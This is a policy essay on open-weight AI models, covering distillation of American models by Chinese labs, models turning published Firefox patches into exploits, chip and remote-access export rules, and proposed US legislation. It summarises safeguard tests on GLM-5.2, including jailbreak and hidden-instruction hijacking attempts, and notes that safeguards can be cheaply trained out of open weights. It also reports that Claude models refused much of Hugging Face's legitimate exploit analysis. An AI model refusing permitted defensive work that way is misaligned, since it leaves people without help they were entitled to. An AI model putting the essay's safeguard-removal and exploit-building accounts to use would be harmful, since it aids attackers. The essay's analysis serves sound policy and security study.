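Security researchers have used the months before open-weight models catch up to fix software. Mozilla used Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the work changed within a few months, partly because models improved and partly because engineers got better at directing them. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, credits two American programs, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, with fixing software before anyone could download models capable of attacking it.

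An Epoch AI study of Firefox shows a gap in this defense. Firefox is open-source, and its developers may publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Anyone can then read the code and see roughly where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and that the attacks would have required only one click from the victim.

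Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix. That helps users who are slow to update, but the code of the fix is still visible. GLM-5.3 trailed the closed frontier models in hacking by six to seven months but could still build the attacks, because the defenders had already done the hardest part by finding the flaws. Installing a fix soon after it is published protects users in this case, however far behind open-weight models are.

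Faster repairs can even create more opportunities for attackers. The developers of Linux, the operating system that most servers run on, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of 2026. Each fix makes the software safer for people who install it, but it can also reveal the vulnerability to attackers, who can then target people who haven't installed it. Closed models can presumably do the same work, so withholding GLM-5.3 would not have removed the problem, though the makers of closed models could have tried to block the requests.

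On December 1, the NCSC announced that two AI models had passed UK AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If no open-weight model can pass the test yet, and open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, the first to pass will be available to download between April and July 2027.

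### Why refusals may not survive distillation

American companies protect their closed models by training them to refuse harmful requests and by running separate filters that check inputs and outputs. The filters are software on the company's servers, so a student model can't acquire them by training on the teacher's answers.

A distilled model may not learn its teacher's refusals. A developer who sends the teacher thousands of ordinary programming tasks gets thousands of solutions and few refusals, and will probably discard the refusals because they contain no solution. The student then learns to program without learning which programs its teacher would refuse to write, so its developer has to teach that separately.

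Developers can also deliberately train a model to copy another model's caution, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude's replies on censored political topics. A model's refusals therefore depend heavily on what its developer wants it to refuse. Cheung warns that distilled models may lose their teachers' safeguards, but doesn't cite a test that measured this. To measure the loss, researchers would have to train the same student model with and without the teacher's refusals and compare the results.

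CAISI tested the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model from one of the companies that U.S. agencies accuse of distillation. It found large differences between kinds of request:

- **Openly malicious hacking requests.** GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30. Public jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around refusals, didn't help much, and often made the answers less detailed.
- **Building exploits step by step.** The model never refused in ten tasks of up to 300 turns each. These tasks had no openly criminal purpose, and a legitimate security tester might ask for the same work.
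- **Sensitive biology questions.** It answered more often and in more detail than American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.
- **Hijacking.** None of 31 public attacks, hidden in material such as emails and calendar entries, made the model follow an attacker's instructions. It withstood custom-made attacks better than other open-weight models but not as well as American closed ones.

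GLM-5.2 therefore has real safeguards, and these results don't show that distillation caused the gaps in them. Z.ai may simply have spent less effort on biology than American companies did. The comparison also included the American companies' filters, but CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might use. The comparison fairly shows which model is easier to misuse, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully each company trained its model. Kimi K3 had a similar gap. TechInformed reports that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks.

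Even if an open-weight model reliably refuses harmful requests, someone who has the weights can retrain or edit them until it stops refusing. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

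Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it gave selected security partners early access. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. They can also cut off a customer later, an option Z.ai gave up when it published the weights. Even if Z.ai released a safer version, people could keep the old one, just as they kept ARTEX after its developer took it down.

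### What an open model adds

Attackers had tools long before GLM-5.3, so the risk of a published model should be judged by how much more harm they can do with it than with the alternatives. Researchers call this its marginal risk. A very dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if equally capable models are easy to get.

Attackers can also use closed models. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* reports that Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which AI agents found ways into networks, moved through them and analyzed what they found for a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Attackers whose accounts are banned can turn to illegal resellers, the same kind of business that Chinese laboratories allegedly used to reach Claude. The NCSC mentions resellers alongside open models, so at least some criminals who lost one source would switch to the other.

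The South Korean attacker seems to have had several alternatives to DeepSeek. ARTEX works with many models, and the attacker already had access to Grok. Without DeepSeek, the thefts might have cost more or taken longer, but they would probably still have been possible. ARTEX may have mattered more than any single model, since it let a person with little expertise direct a model against many targets.

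Unlike someone using a stolen or resold account, an attacker with open weights can still remove the model's refusals, can't lose access, and leaves no record of requests on a developer's servers. These advantages matter most to people who plan to run attacks continuously for months, and less to someone who needs a single piece of advice, which a closed model may give if the request looks innocent.

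Defenders benefit from some of the same properties. A bank can use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses without sending a description of its network to another company, and a small software project can do so without waiting for Anthropic's approval. The NCSC notes that programs like ARTEX began as tools for authorized testing. GLM-5.3 will build exploits, which is useful for that work because testers often have to prove that a flaw is serious before anyone will fix it. Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably depends on how quickly organizations can act on what they find. A company that takes months to fix a known flaw may have been better off when such flaws were hard for everyone to find.

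The evidence on biology is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive questions than American models, which shows that its safeguards are weaker but not that it makes anyone more dangerous. To measure marginal risk, researchers would have to compare how far people get with the model and how far others get with only textbooks, search engines and older models. Detailed but wrong answers could even hold back the people using the model.

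Judging each release against what is already available also understates the risk that builds up over many releases. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, another model with the same skills adds almost nothing to the risk, and a slightly better one adds only a little. A developer could make that argument for every release, and after a year of small steps criminals would have a far more capable model than they started with. The argument is weakest for the first open-weight model with a new skill, such as breaking into a network with no planted flaws, because no free equivalent would already exist and no one could recall the model once it was released.

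## Limiting access to model outputs and chips

Because nobody can recall a published model, American officials have concentrated on the inputs to future models. Chinese laboratories get two of these inputs, advanced chips and the outputs of existing models, partly from the United States. The U.S. government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but it has no comparable control on model outputs.

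### Why text is harder to control than chips

Export controls suit physical goods, since a seller needs a license to ship a restricted chip to China and customs officers can inspect the shipment. But a model's abilities can leave the country as text, through a service that sells to anyone with an approved account. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, doesn't treat API outputs as controlled items, according to CNAS. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that distillation therefore undercuts the chip controls. A laboratory that trains on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of Anthropic's computing power without owning the chips.

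CNAS counters that chips still limit how much distilled text a developer can use to improve its models, and how many people can use those models. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* also argues that distilling at scale takes substantial computing power. CNAS's point about users is stronger, because one pass over distilled text takes little computation. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight a model uses, so a model the size of R1 could train once on 100 billion tokens with about half a percent of the computation that went into R1. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have taken that many tokens from Claude. Chips matter more for building a base model that can make good use of the text, for the reinforcement learning that follows, and for serving customers.

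### What the law says about distillation

Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the laws against stealing intellectual property are a poor fit for unauthorized distillation, which American officials often call theft. Copyright can cover a model's code, which a distiller never sees, but generally not its answers, because an AI system can't be an author. Distilling a model doesn't in itself copy a patented method, and the frontier companies haven't claimed that it does. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and a model's ordinary answers go to every customer.

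The trade-secret argument has become stronger since Sokhansanj wrote in July. Sokhansanj conceded that the case would be different if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, but there was no evidence that they could. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new defenses had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, that data was mainly Claude's reasoning, so distillers had apparently been getting some of what Anthropic tried to hide. No court has yet decided whether getting some of the hidden reasoning would be enough for a trade-secret claim.

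Distillers face greater legal risk when they use false accounts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorization. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms generally isn't enough to violate the Act. But someone who returns under a false name after a company has closed their account may be bypassing a real barrier to access. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials to extract records from a state website. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may also be wire fraud.

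Such a case would be harder to win against a laboratory in Beijing. According to Just Security, criminal charges against people in China are difficult to enforce. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that resold stolen access to its AI service, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. The administration and Congress have therefore looked for measures that don't require a defendant to appear in court.

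### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress

NSTM-4, the memorandum that Michael Kratsios signed on April 23, 2026, made distillation a national security issue. It committed the government to sharing information with American AI companies and holding foreign distillers accountable. According to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), it also described existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws as inadequate for distillation on this scale. A memorandum from the White House science office can set priorities for agencies, but it can't create new penalties. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI partly fulfilled the commitment to share information.

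The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would add penalties for extracting American models' capabilities. Within 180 days of its passage, the State and Commerce departments and other agencies would have to identify foreign entities that do this and those that sell them fraudulent access, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8283*. The State Department would name them on a public list for up to five years. The committee that controls the Entity List, the government's main export blacklist, would have to decide whether to add them, and the president could freeze their American assets.

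The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 22, a week after it was introduced. The bill has made little visible progress since. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill will expire if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), by Congress's budget office (CBO), estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, which would pay for the equivalent of five full-time employees and online platforms for sharing warnings. The office expects the bill to affect "very few" additional people and entities. A short list of companies could still deter others, but five people would have a lot of evidence to check, and 何 reports a worry that the government would just repeat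 the AI companies' accusations. Critics want a public summary of the evidence against each listed company.

The critics also object that the bill relies too much on terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect rewrite the conditions for federal sanctions by editing its website. They want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) aims to protect "closed-source, American-owned" models, so distilling OpenAI's published gpt-oss models would fall outside its purpose.

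A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it would have the standards agency NIST define a distillation attack, distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers, and write voluntary guidance for preventing such attacks. One sponsor, Representative Pat Harrigan, believes China is choosing to stay six to twelve months behind, at "5 to 10% of the spend", while American companies pay for the research. MiniMax's and Z.ai's compute budgets are roughly that small compared with Anthropic's, but a shortage of chips and money would have the same result even if China were not choosing to stay behind.

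### Blacklists and sanctions

The Commerce Department could put a Chinese developer on the Entity List without a new law if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens U.S. security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers would then need a license to sell the company anything covered by U.S. export rules, and the department would normally refuse. According to Just Security, the listing would override a January 2026 policy that lets Chinese commercial buyers apply for Nvidia's H200 chips case by case.

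A listing wouldn't necessarily stop the company from buying access to Claude or GPT. BIS doesn't treat API access as a controlled item, so CNAS thinks a listing might not forbid American hosts from serving the company, though it would oblige them to screen their customers and make them nervous about doing so. Z.ai, which is already listed, offers some evidence. Commerce added it under its other name, Zhipu, in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernization. Since then Z.ai has published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Anthropic says Z.ai distilled the hacking skills of leading American models. GLM-5.3 might have been even better without the listing, but if Anthropic is right, the listing didn't cut off Z.ai's access to American models' outputs.

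As of mid-October, the government had added no developer to the export blacklist over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). On November 24, Commerce added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and six companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based provider of computing power, citing the risk that they would divert chips to China (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will contest the decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Alibaba itself has been on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies since June (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). That list mainly affects government purchasing.

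Emergency sanctions would reach further. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares a national emergency can forbid Americans to deal with particular foreigners. CNAS recommends first sanctioning the resellers and barring American companies from providing AI services to the Chinese laboratories, which would close the gap in the Entity List. If the laboratories kept distilling, CNAS recommends that the president freeze their American assets and bar Americans from doing business with them. Just Security proposes a similar escalation, with conditions for lifting each step, because the purpose is to change the laboratories' behavior.

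Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, saying officials had found "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). If these are only phrases typical of Claude or GPT, they don't prove deliberate distillation. The government might have better unpublished evidence, but Just Security's plan depends on a record strong enough to justify each step.

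Another law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, requires the president to impose at least five of twelve sanctions on foreigners who knowingly steal important trade secrets. The government used it for the first time in February 2026. IAPS suggests considering these sanctions against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but admits that treating a model's outputs as a trade secret would be new. Just Security prefers emergency powers for that reason.

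Blocking sanctions could also hurt American companies and their allies. Businesses that have built Chinese models into their work would face disruption, and Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to refine. Those risks already affect enforcement. When President Trump was asked in November why Commerce had been slow to act against Megaspeed, he suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

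### Chips rented in other countries

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips can rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. In November, the Commerce Department restricted this too. According to BIS (2026), the new rule keeps companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation.

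The rule controls the chips in the data center. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers them needs a license if they know the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under U.S. arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, at one data center or several linked ones. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

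That many H100s would need about five months at typical efficiency to repeat R1's training. They could train a model of the same size for one pass over 100 billion tokens of Claude's answers in under a day. The rule therefore seriously hinders building a large new model abroad, but it still allows extensive fine-tuning of an existing one on distilled text.

The rule took effect on November 19. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licenses, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule formally ended Biden-era controls on exporting some AI model weights, which the Trump administration had already said it wouldn't enforce.

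These limits may soon slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing access. With a twelve-month gap, its newest major model would be six months old on average instead of three. Even if each release came as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot's average lag would grow by about three months.

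Moonshot may not lose all of that access. The license requirement depends on what sellers and data-center operators know about their customers, and it doesn't affect chips already in China. Companies might also challenge the rule in court. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about earlier overseas data centers "contestable". The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access, and CNAS says it could cover access to models as well as chips. The bill has passed the House but still needs to pass the Senate.

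### Sharing warnings between companies

If a laboratory spreads its requests over several American companies, each company sees only part of the campaign. The companies could piece it together by sharing account details, network addresses and usage patterns, but their lawyers have two concerns.

One is antitrust law, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competitors. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and Congress wrote an exemption into law the next year. CNAS thinks distillation fits these rules poorly because it involves misuse of a commercial service, with no malware or break-in. The exemption was also temporary, and when Sokhansanj wrote in July, Congress had extended it only to September 30.

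The other is the Stored Communications Act, which limits what a provider can disclose about its customers. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own "rights or property", but it isn't settled whether this covers regular sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the two agencies to clarify both laws. It also suggests that companies compare digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts without revealing the prompts themselves, as social media companies do with terrorist videos. Matching fingerprints at two companies would suggest a coordinated campaign.

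This would have few downsides compared with sanctions, and the agencies could withdraw their guidance if companies abused it. But gaps in membership would weaken it. In June, xAI didn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that CNAS considers best suited to the work. Services that pass requests on to many models earn more when traffic grows, so they have less reason to look for distillers.

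### What the companies' defenses cost

Companies can check customers' identities, watch for unusual patterns of use, hide or summarize their models' reasoning, and make answers less useful to suspected distillers. They can also delay a model's release or limit it to selected customers. Anthropic has published the most about how well such measures work.

许 reports that in Anthropic's own test, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, failing 44% more tasks. Summaries made distillation noticeably less effective, but the student model could still program well.

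Anthropic estimates that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less model output, which leaves a tenfold range in how much they still get. If a laboratory used to collect 100 billion tokens, a 90 percent cut would leave it with 10 billion, more than Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A 99 percent cut would leave it with 1 billion.

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' requests amounting to trillions of tokens. In February, Lambert estimated MiniMax's and Moonshot's combined total at no more than 400 billion. Anthropic's figure may include prompts and failed attempts, but it supports CNAS's view that the first counts missed a lot. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. Anthropic could easily afford to lose that, but a smaller company might find it harder to turn distillers away.

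These restrictions also affect honest customers. Some developers have to update their software because of new limits on editing a conversation's history. Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of requests, and since September customers have been charged for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake. A company that sends 10,000 requests a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked each day. If one request in a thousand came from a distiller and the filter caught them all, as many as half of the blocked requests could still be legitimate.

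Researchers are more likely than most customers to be mistaken for distillers, because testing a model for bias or errors may involve sending thousands of variations on the same question. If the company refuses their requests, researchers at least know that something has gone wrong. If it quietly makes the answers worse, they may publish misleading results about the model. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for outsiders to find out why it made a mistake.

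Identity checks discourage people who can't or won't show documents, though they might have spared American users the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos.

### Where to draw the line

American companies also distill models. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies." Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three large American laboratories from everyone else.

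Fedasiuk, Sokhansanj and the critics of H.R. 8283 would all take much the same approach and punish the fraud but not distillation itself. This protects a university that distills an open-weight model, or a startup that has permission from the teacher model's owner. The routing service OpenRouter already lets customers limit their requests to models whose developers allow distillation. A harder case is a company that opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and then trains a competing model in breach of the terms. Under a fraud test, the teacher model's owner could sue for breach of contract, but the government would not intervene.

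The Fudan scholars' complaint of a double standard also comes up in the United States. Just Security responds that authors can sue American laboratories in American courts for using their work, while Chinese laboratories used thousands of fraudulent accounts and can pass what they learn to China's military. These differences give the government a good reason to act even if the American companies behaved no better. The strength of that reason depends on how much distillation has helped China's military, and there is little public evidence of such help.

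Tighter restrictions could also drive honest customers to Chinese models, which anyone can download without showing identification. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. American developers' defenses against distillation probably have little effect on that choice, because most businesses care more about a large difference in price than about one mistaken block per thousand requests. Anthropic also has no commercial customers in China to lose. Region-wide bans and long delays before release would drive away more people. Anthropic worries that distillers will switch to whichever American model has the weakest defenses, so it wants other developers and hosts to adopt similar measures.

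Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, argues that American laboratories should distill as well. That would do little for the leading laboratories, which have few better models to distill. It could help American developers of open-weight models, who can already distill Chinese models such as GLM. Distilling Claude or GPT would help them more, but they would need permission from their competitors.

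Sokhansanj wants CAISI to find out how much distillation improves dangerous skills before the government takes stronger measures, but CNAS says policymakers can't wait for complete information. The government could act now on some measures and wait on others. Guidance on sharing warnings would be worth having even if distillation turned out to matter little, but freezing a company's assets would then be hard to justify.

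Chinese laboratories' progress should slow if Anthropic's defenses work and Claude's reasoning was important to those laboratories. Their next models might have provided some of the missing evidence, but the rule on rented chips took effect five weeks after Anthropic announced its results. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

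## Whether the United States should support, restrict or exclude open-weight models

The measures against distillation and rented chips limit what Chinese laboratories can get from the United States. They leave open how the U.S. government should treat open-weight models, both those that Americans publish and the Chinese ones that Americans download. No federal law generally forbids publishing or downloading them. U.S. policy has consisted mostly of reports, plans and voluntary arrangements, and has changed direction more than once.

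### How policy has treated published weights

In July 2024 the Commerce Department finished a report on open-weight models that President Biden had ordered the year before. The department found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government watch for risks and be ready to act if they grew.

Six months later, in a rule dated January 13, 2025, Commerce put model weights under export control for the first time. The rule covered only closed models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek's R1. It exempted models whose developers had published the weights, which left most open development outside the controls, as *The open-weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. A company might need a license to send its weights to one foreign customer but could publish the same file without one. The Trump administration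 announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The controls on weights formally ended in November 2026.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models, but promised to help startups and researchers get computing power, on the grounds that open models could become global standards. Two weeks later OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, its first open release in years. The release followed what Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) describes as a flood of Chinese models.

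Moonshot's Kimi K3 put that support in doubt a year later. In July 2026 officials were reportedly discussing trade blacklists, security warnings and an executive order aimed at open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia led an open letter in response, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and organizations signed it, asking for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared training data and tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

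In August the White House published a national security technology strategy that names 15 critical areas. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, notes that open weights don't appear in the strategy's 24 pages. The omission may mean little, because the White House doesn't present its lists as complete and its science office still has to produce a separate plan for AI.

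### A testing framework without open models

The government's main program for testing new models comes from an executive order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing, and it does not distinguish between open and closed models.

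That distinction first appeared in the detailed framework, which officials showed to companies on August 4. According to people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open ones after their release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Mitchell reported the next day that officials had told the companies they might add open models later (*SCOOP*, 2026). The White House kept the text private, and in October Conner was still asking which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

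Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons for the exemption. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so a safety review would achieve little, and the administration wants American companies to publish more models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the administration is "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open ...".

The first reason is weak because the classified test measures what a model can do, and removing its safeguards doesn't reduce that. Banks and hospitals could still use an early result to judge how long they have to prepare. The timing of the test also matters more for open models because their developers can't withdraw them after a bad result. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) predicts that the exemption will become harder to defend if open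 models approach the hacking skills of closed ones.

### What American companies publish

American open-weight models include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines. They compete well in smaller sizes, where gpt-oss has been one of the most downloaded models of its class, but have been weaker in large sizes. The House committees that investigated Airbnb and DoorDash concluded in November that the United States had no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance businesses wanted. In October the three most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

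Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, narrowed the difference. Raschka's lags can be used to compare Ergo and two Kimi models by the date when closed models first reached each one's score.

| Model | Weights published | Closed models first reached its score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | April 23, 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 1, 2026 | June 9, 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4, 2026 | September 1, 2026 |

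By this measure, the best American open-weight model is better than the model that alarmed Washington in July, but it is 12 weeks of frontier progress behind the best Chinese one. The comparison relies on a single index and does not include price, which matters at least as much to a company that handles 80,000 customer messages a day.

### Competing for users

The signers of the July letter and Lambert, the open-model researcher, want the United States to publish strong models of its own. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments, universities and startups will never train a frontier model and will build on whichever open models are good and cheap. Restricting American releases, it argues, would therefore push them to Chinese models without slowing China down. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*,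 warns that America's strategy of leading through frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models.

Many supporters would also profit from this policy. Nvidia gains whenever another model creates demand for chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. DoorDash signed the letter while congressional investigators were examining its use of Chinese models, and Lambert's company, Interconnects AI, signed too. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed although they earn their money from closed models, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on every side has kept the debate shallow.

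It is harder to say who would pay to develop open-weight models. A company that publishes the weights of its best model lets competing hosting companies sell access to it, and investors have put far less money into open-weight startups than into OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites Linux and Android as open systems that became the basis of profitable businesses, but calls the analogy imperfect. Google could afford to give Android away because it made money from advertising on phones. Nvidia and Amazon can similarly make money from chips and cloud computing, but Thinking Machines has no such business.

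Public money could fill part of the gap. Lambert's ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, has called for at least one laboratory with 10,000 or more leading AI chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 10,000 would cost about $175 million a year. Those chips could repeat the computation behind R1 in under two weeks, leaving most of the year for experiments. MiniMax spent more than $175 million on research and development in six months, but a federal program could easily afford that amount. The House committees' chairmen have asked Trump to give open-weight developers access to federal computers and to have agencies use their models.

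### How much American weights would help China

An American open-weight model would also be available in China, where people could run it and developers could use it as a free teacher. How much this helps them depends on how good the model is. Someone in China can use the better of two models: the best Chinese one, which trails the closed frontier by $L$ months, and the best American open-weight one, which trails it by $r$ months. The best model they can get therefore trails by

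$$L_{\text{available}} = \min(L, r)$$

The top row of the table uses Raschka's rounded figures, and the others are illustrations.

| Situation | Chinese models trail by ($L$) | American open-weight models trail by ($r$) | Best model available in China trails by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2026 | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| American open-weight models catch up with Chinese ones | 3 | 3 | 3 |
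| An American laboratory publishes nearly its best model | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip controls and defenses against distillation succeed | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Ergo therefore adds little to the general ability of the models China already has. American developers could even match Moonshot without improving on the best model available in China, and a model at that level could compete for Airbnb's business in routine work such as summarizing support calls. China would gain more if an American laboratory tried to win users by publishing a model much better than the Chinese ones.

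The last row shows how one policy can partly undo another. Suppose chip rules and Anthropic's defenses pushed Chinese models from three months behind to nine. An American open-weight model six months behind would then be the best model available in China, and Washington would lose three of the six months it had gained. If Washington had also funded the model's training, it would have subsidized China's AI effort as well as its own.

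The formula leaves out a model's value as a teacher. A developer with the weights gets the teacher's full probabilities as well as its text, can use it to grade answers without waiting for a remote server, and can't lose access. A model that is worse overall may still be better at one skill, such as exploit development, where K3 was weak. According to U.S. agencies, Moonshot has used one of the gpt-oss models, though nobody has shown how much it gained.

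American developers also benefit from open release. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, a San Francisco startup currently gains more from distilling open models for free than the Chinese developer Moonshot does. That would change if American open models took the lead, or if Beijing stopped its companies from releasing their model weights.

### Keeping the most capable models closed

Anthropic publishes no weights for Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known critic of releasing very capable models, but he doesn't want a ban. In a July post for Anthropic, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with much of the industry letter, but disagreed with its claim that wide access helps defenders.

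Biology is Amodei's main example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while vaccinating a population takes years even in the best case. Software is different because a company can install a fix overnight. If he is right about biology, a few months' warning before an open-weight model catches up would be far too short. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much current models would help such an attacker, so he wants models tested for this before release.

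Anthropic instead gives vetted organizations early access to its hacking models through Project Glasswing, without releasing the weights, according to The Next Web. This can leave out people who need help urgently. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Both models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an exploit like launching one, according to Brookings. Hugging Face then turned to Nvidia's compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which did help. Vetted access might also have worked, but only if Anthropic had approved Hugging Face in advance.

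Keeping a model closed also restricts a capability only until someone else releases a model that has it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. In the case of Claude Mythos Preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reportedly matched its ability to build exploits about five months later, and no U.S. decision about model weights could have delayed that.

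Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that open weights are probably unsustainable in the long run, but that an immediate ban is unnecessary because closed models are about six months ahead and people could use them to prepare before open models catch up. Six months is toward the high end of recent estimates, and the argument assumes that someone would use the time. The argument is stronger for securing software than for developing vaccines.

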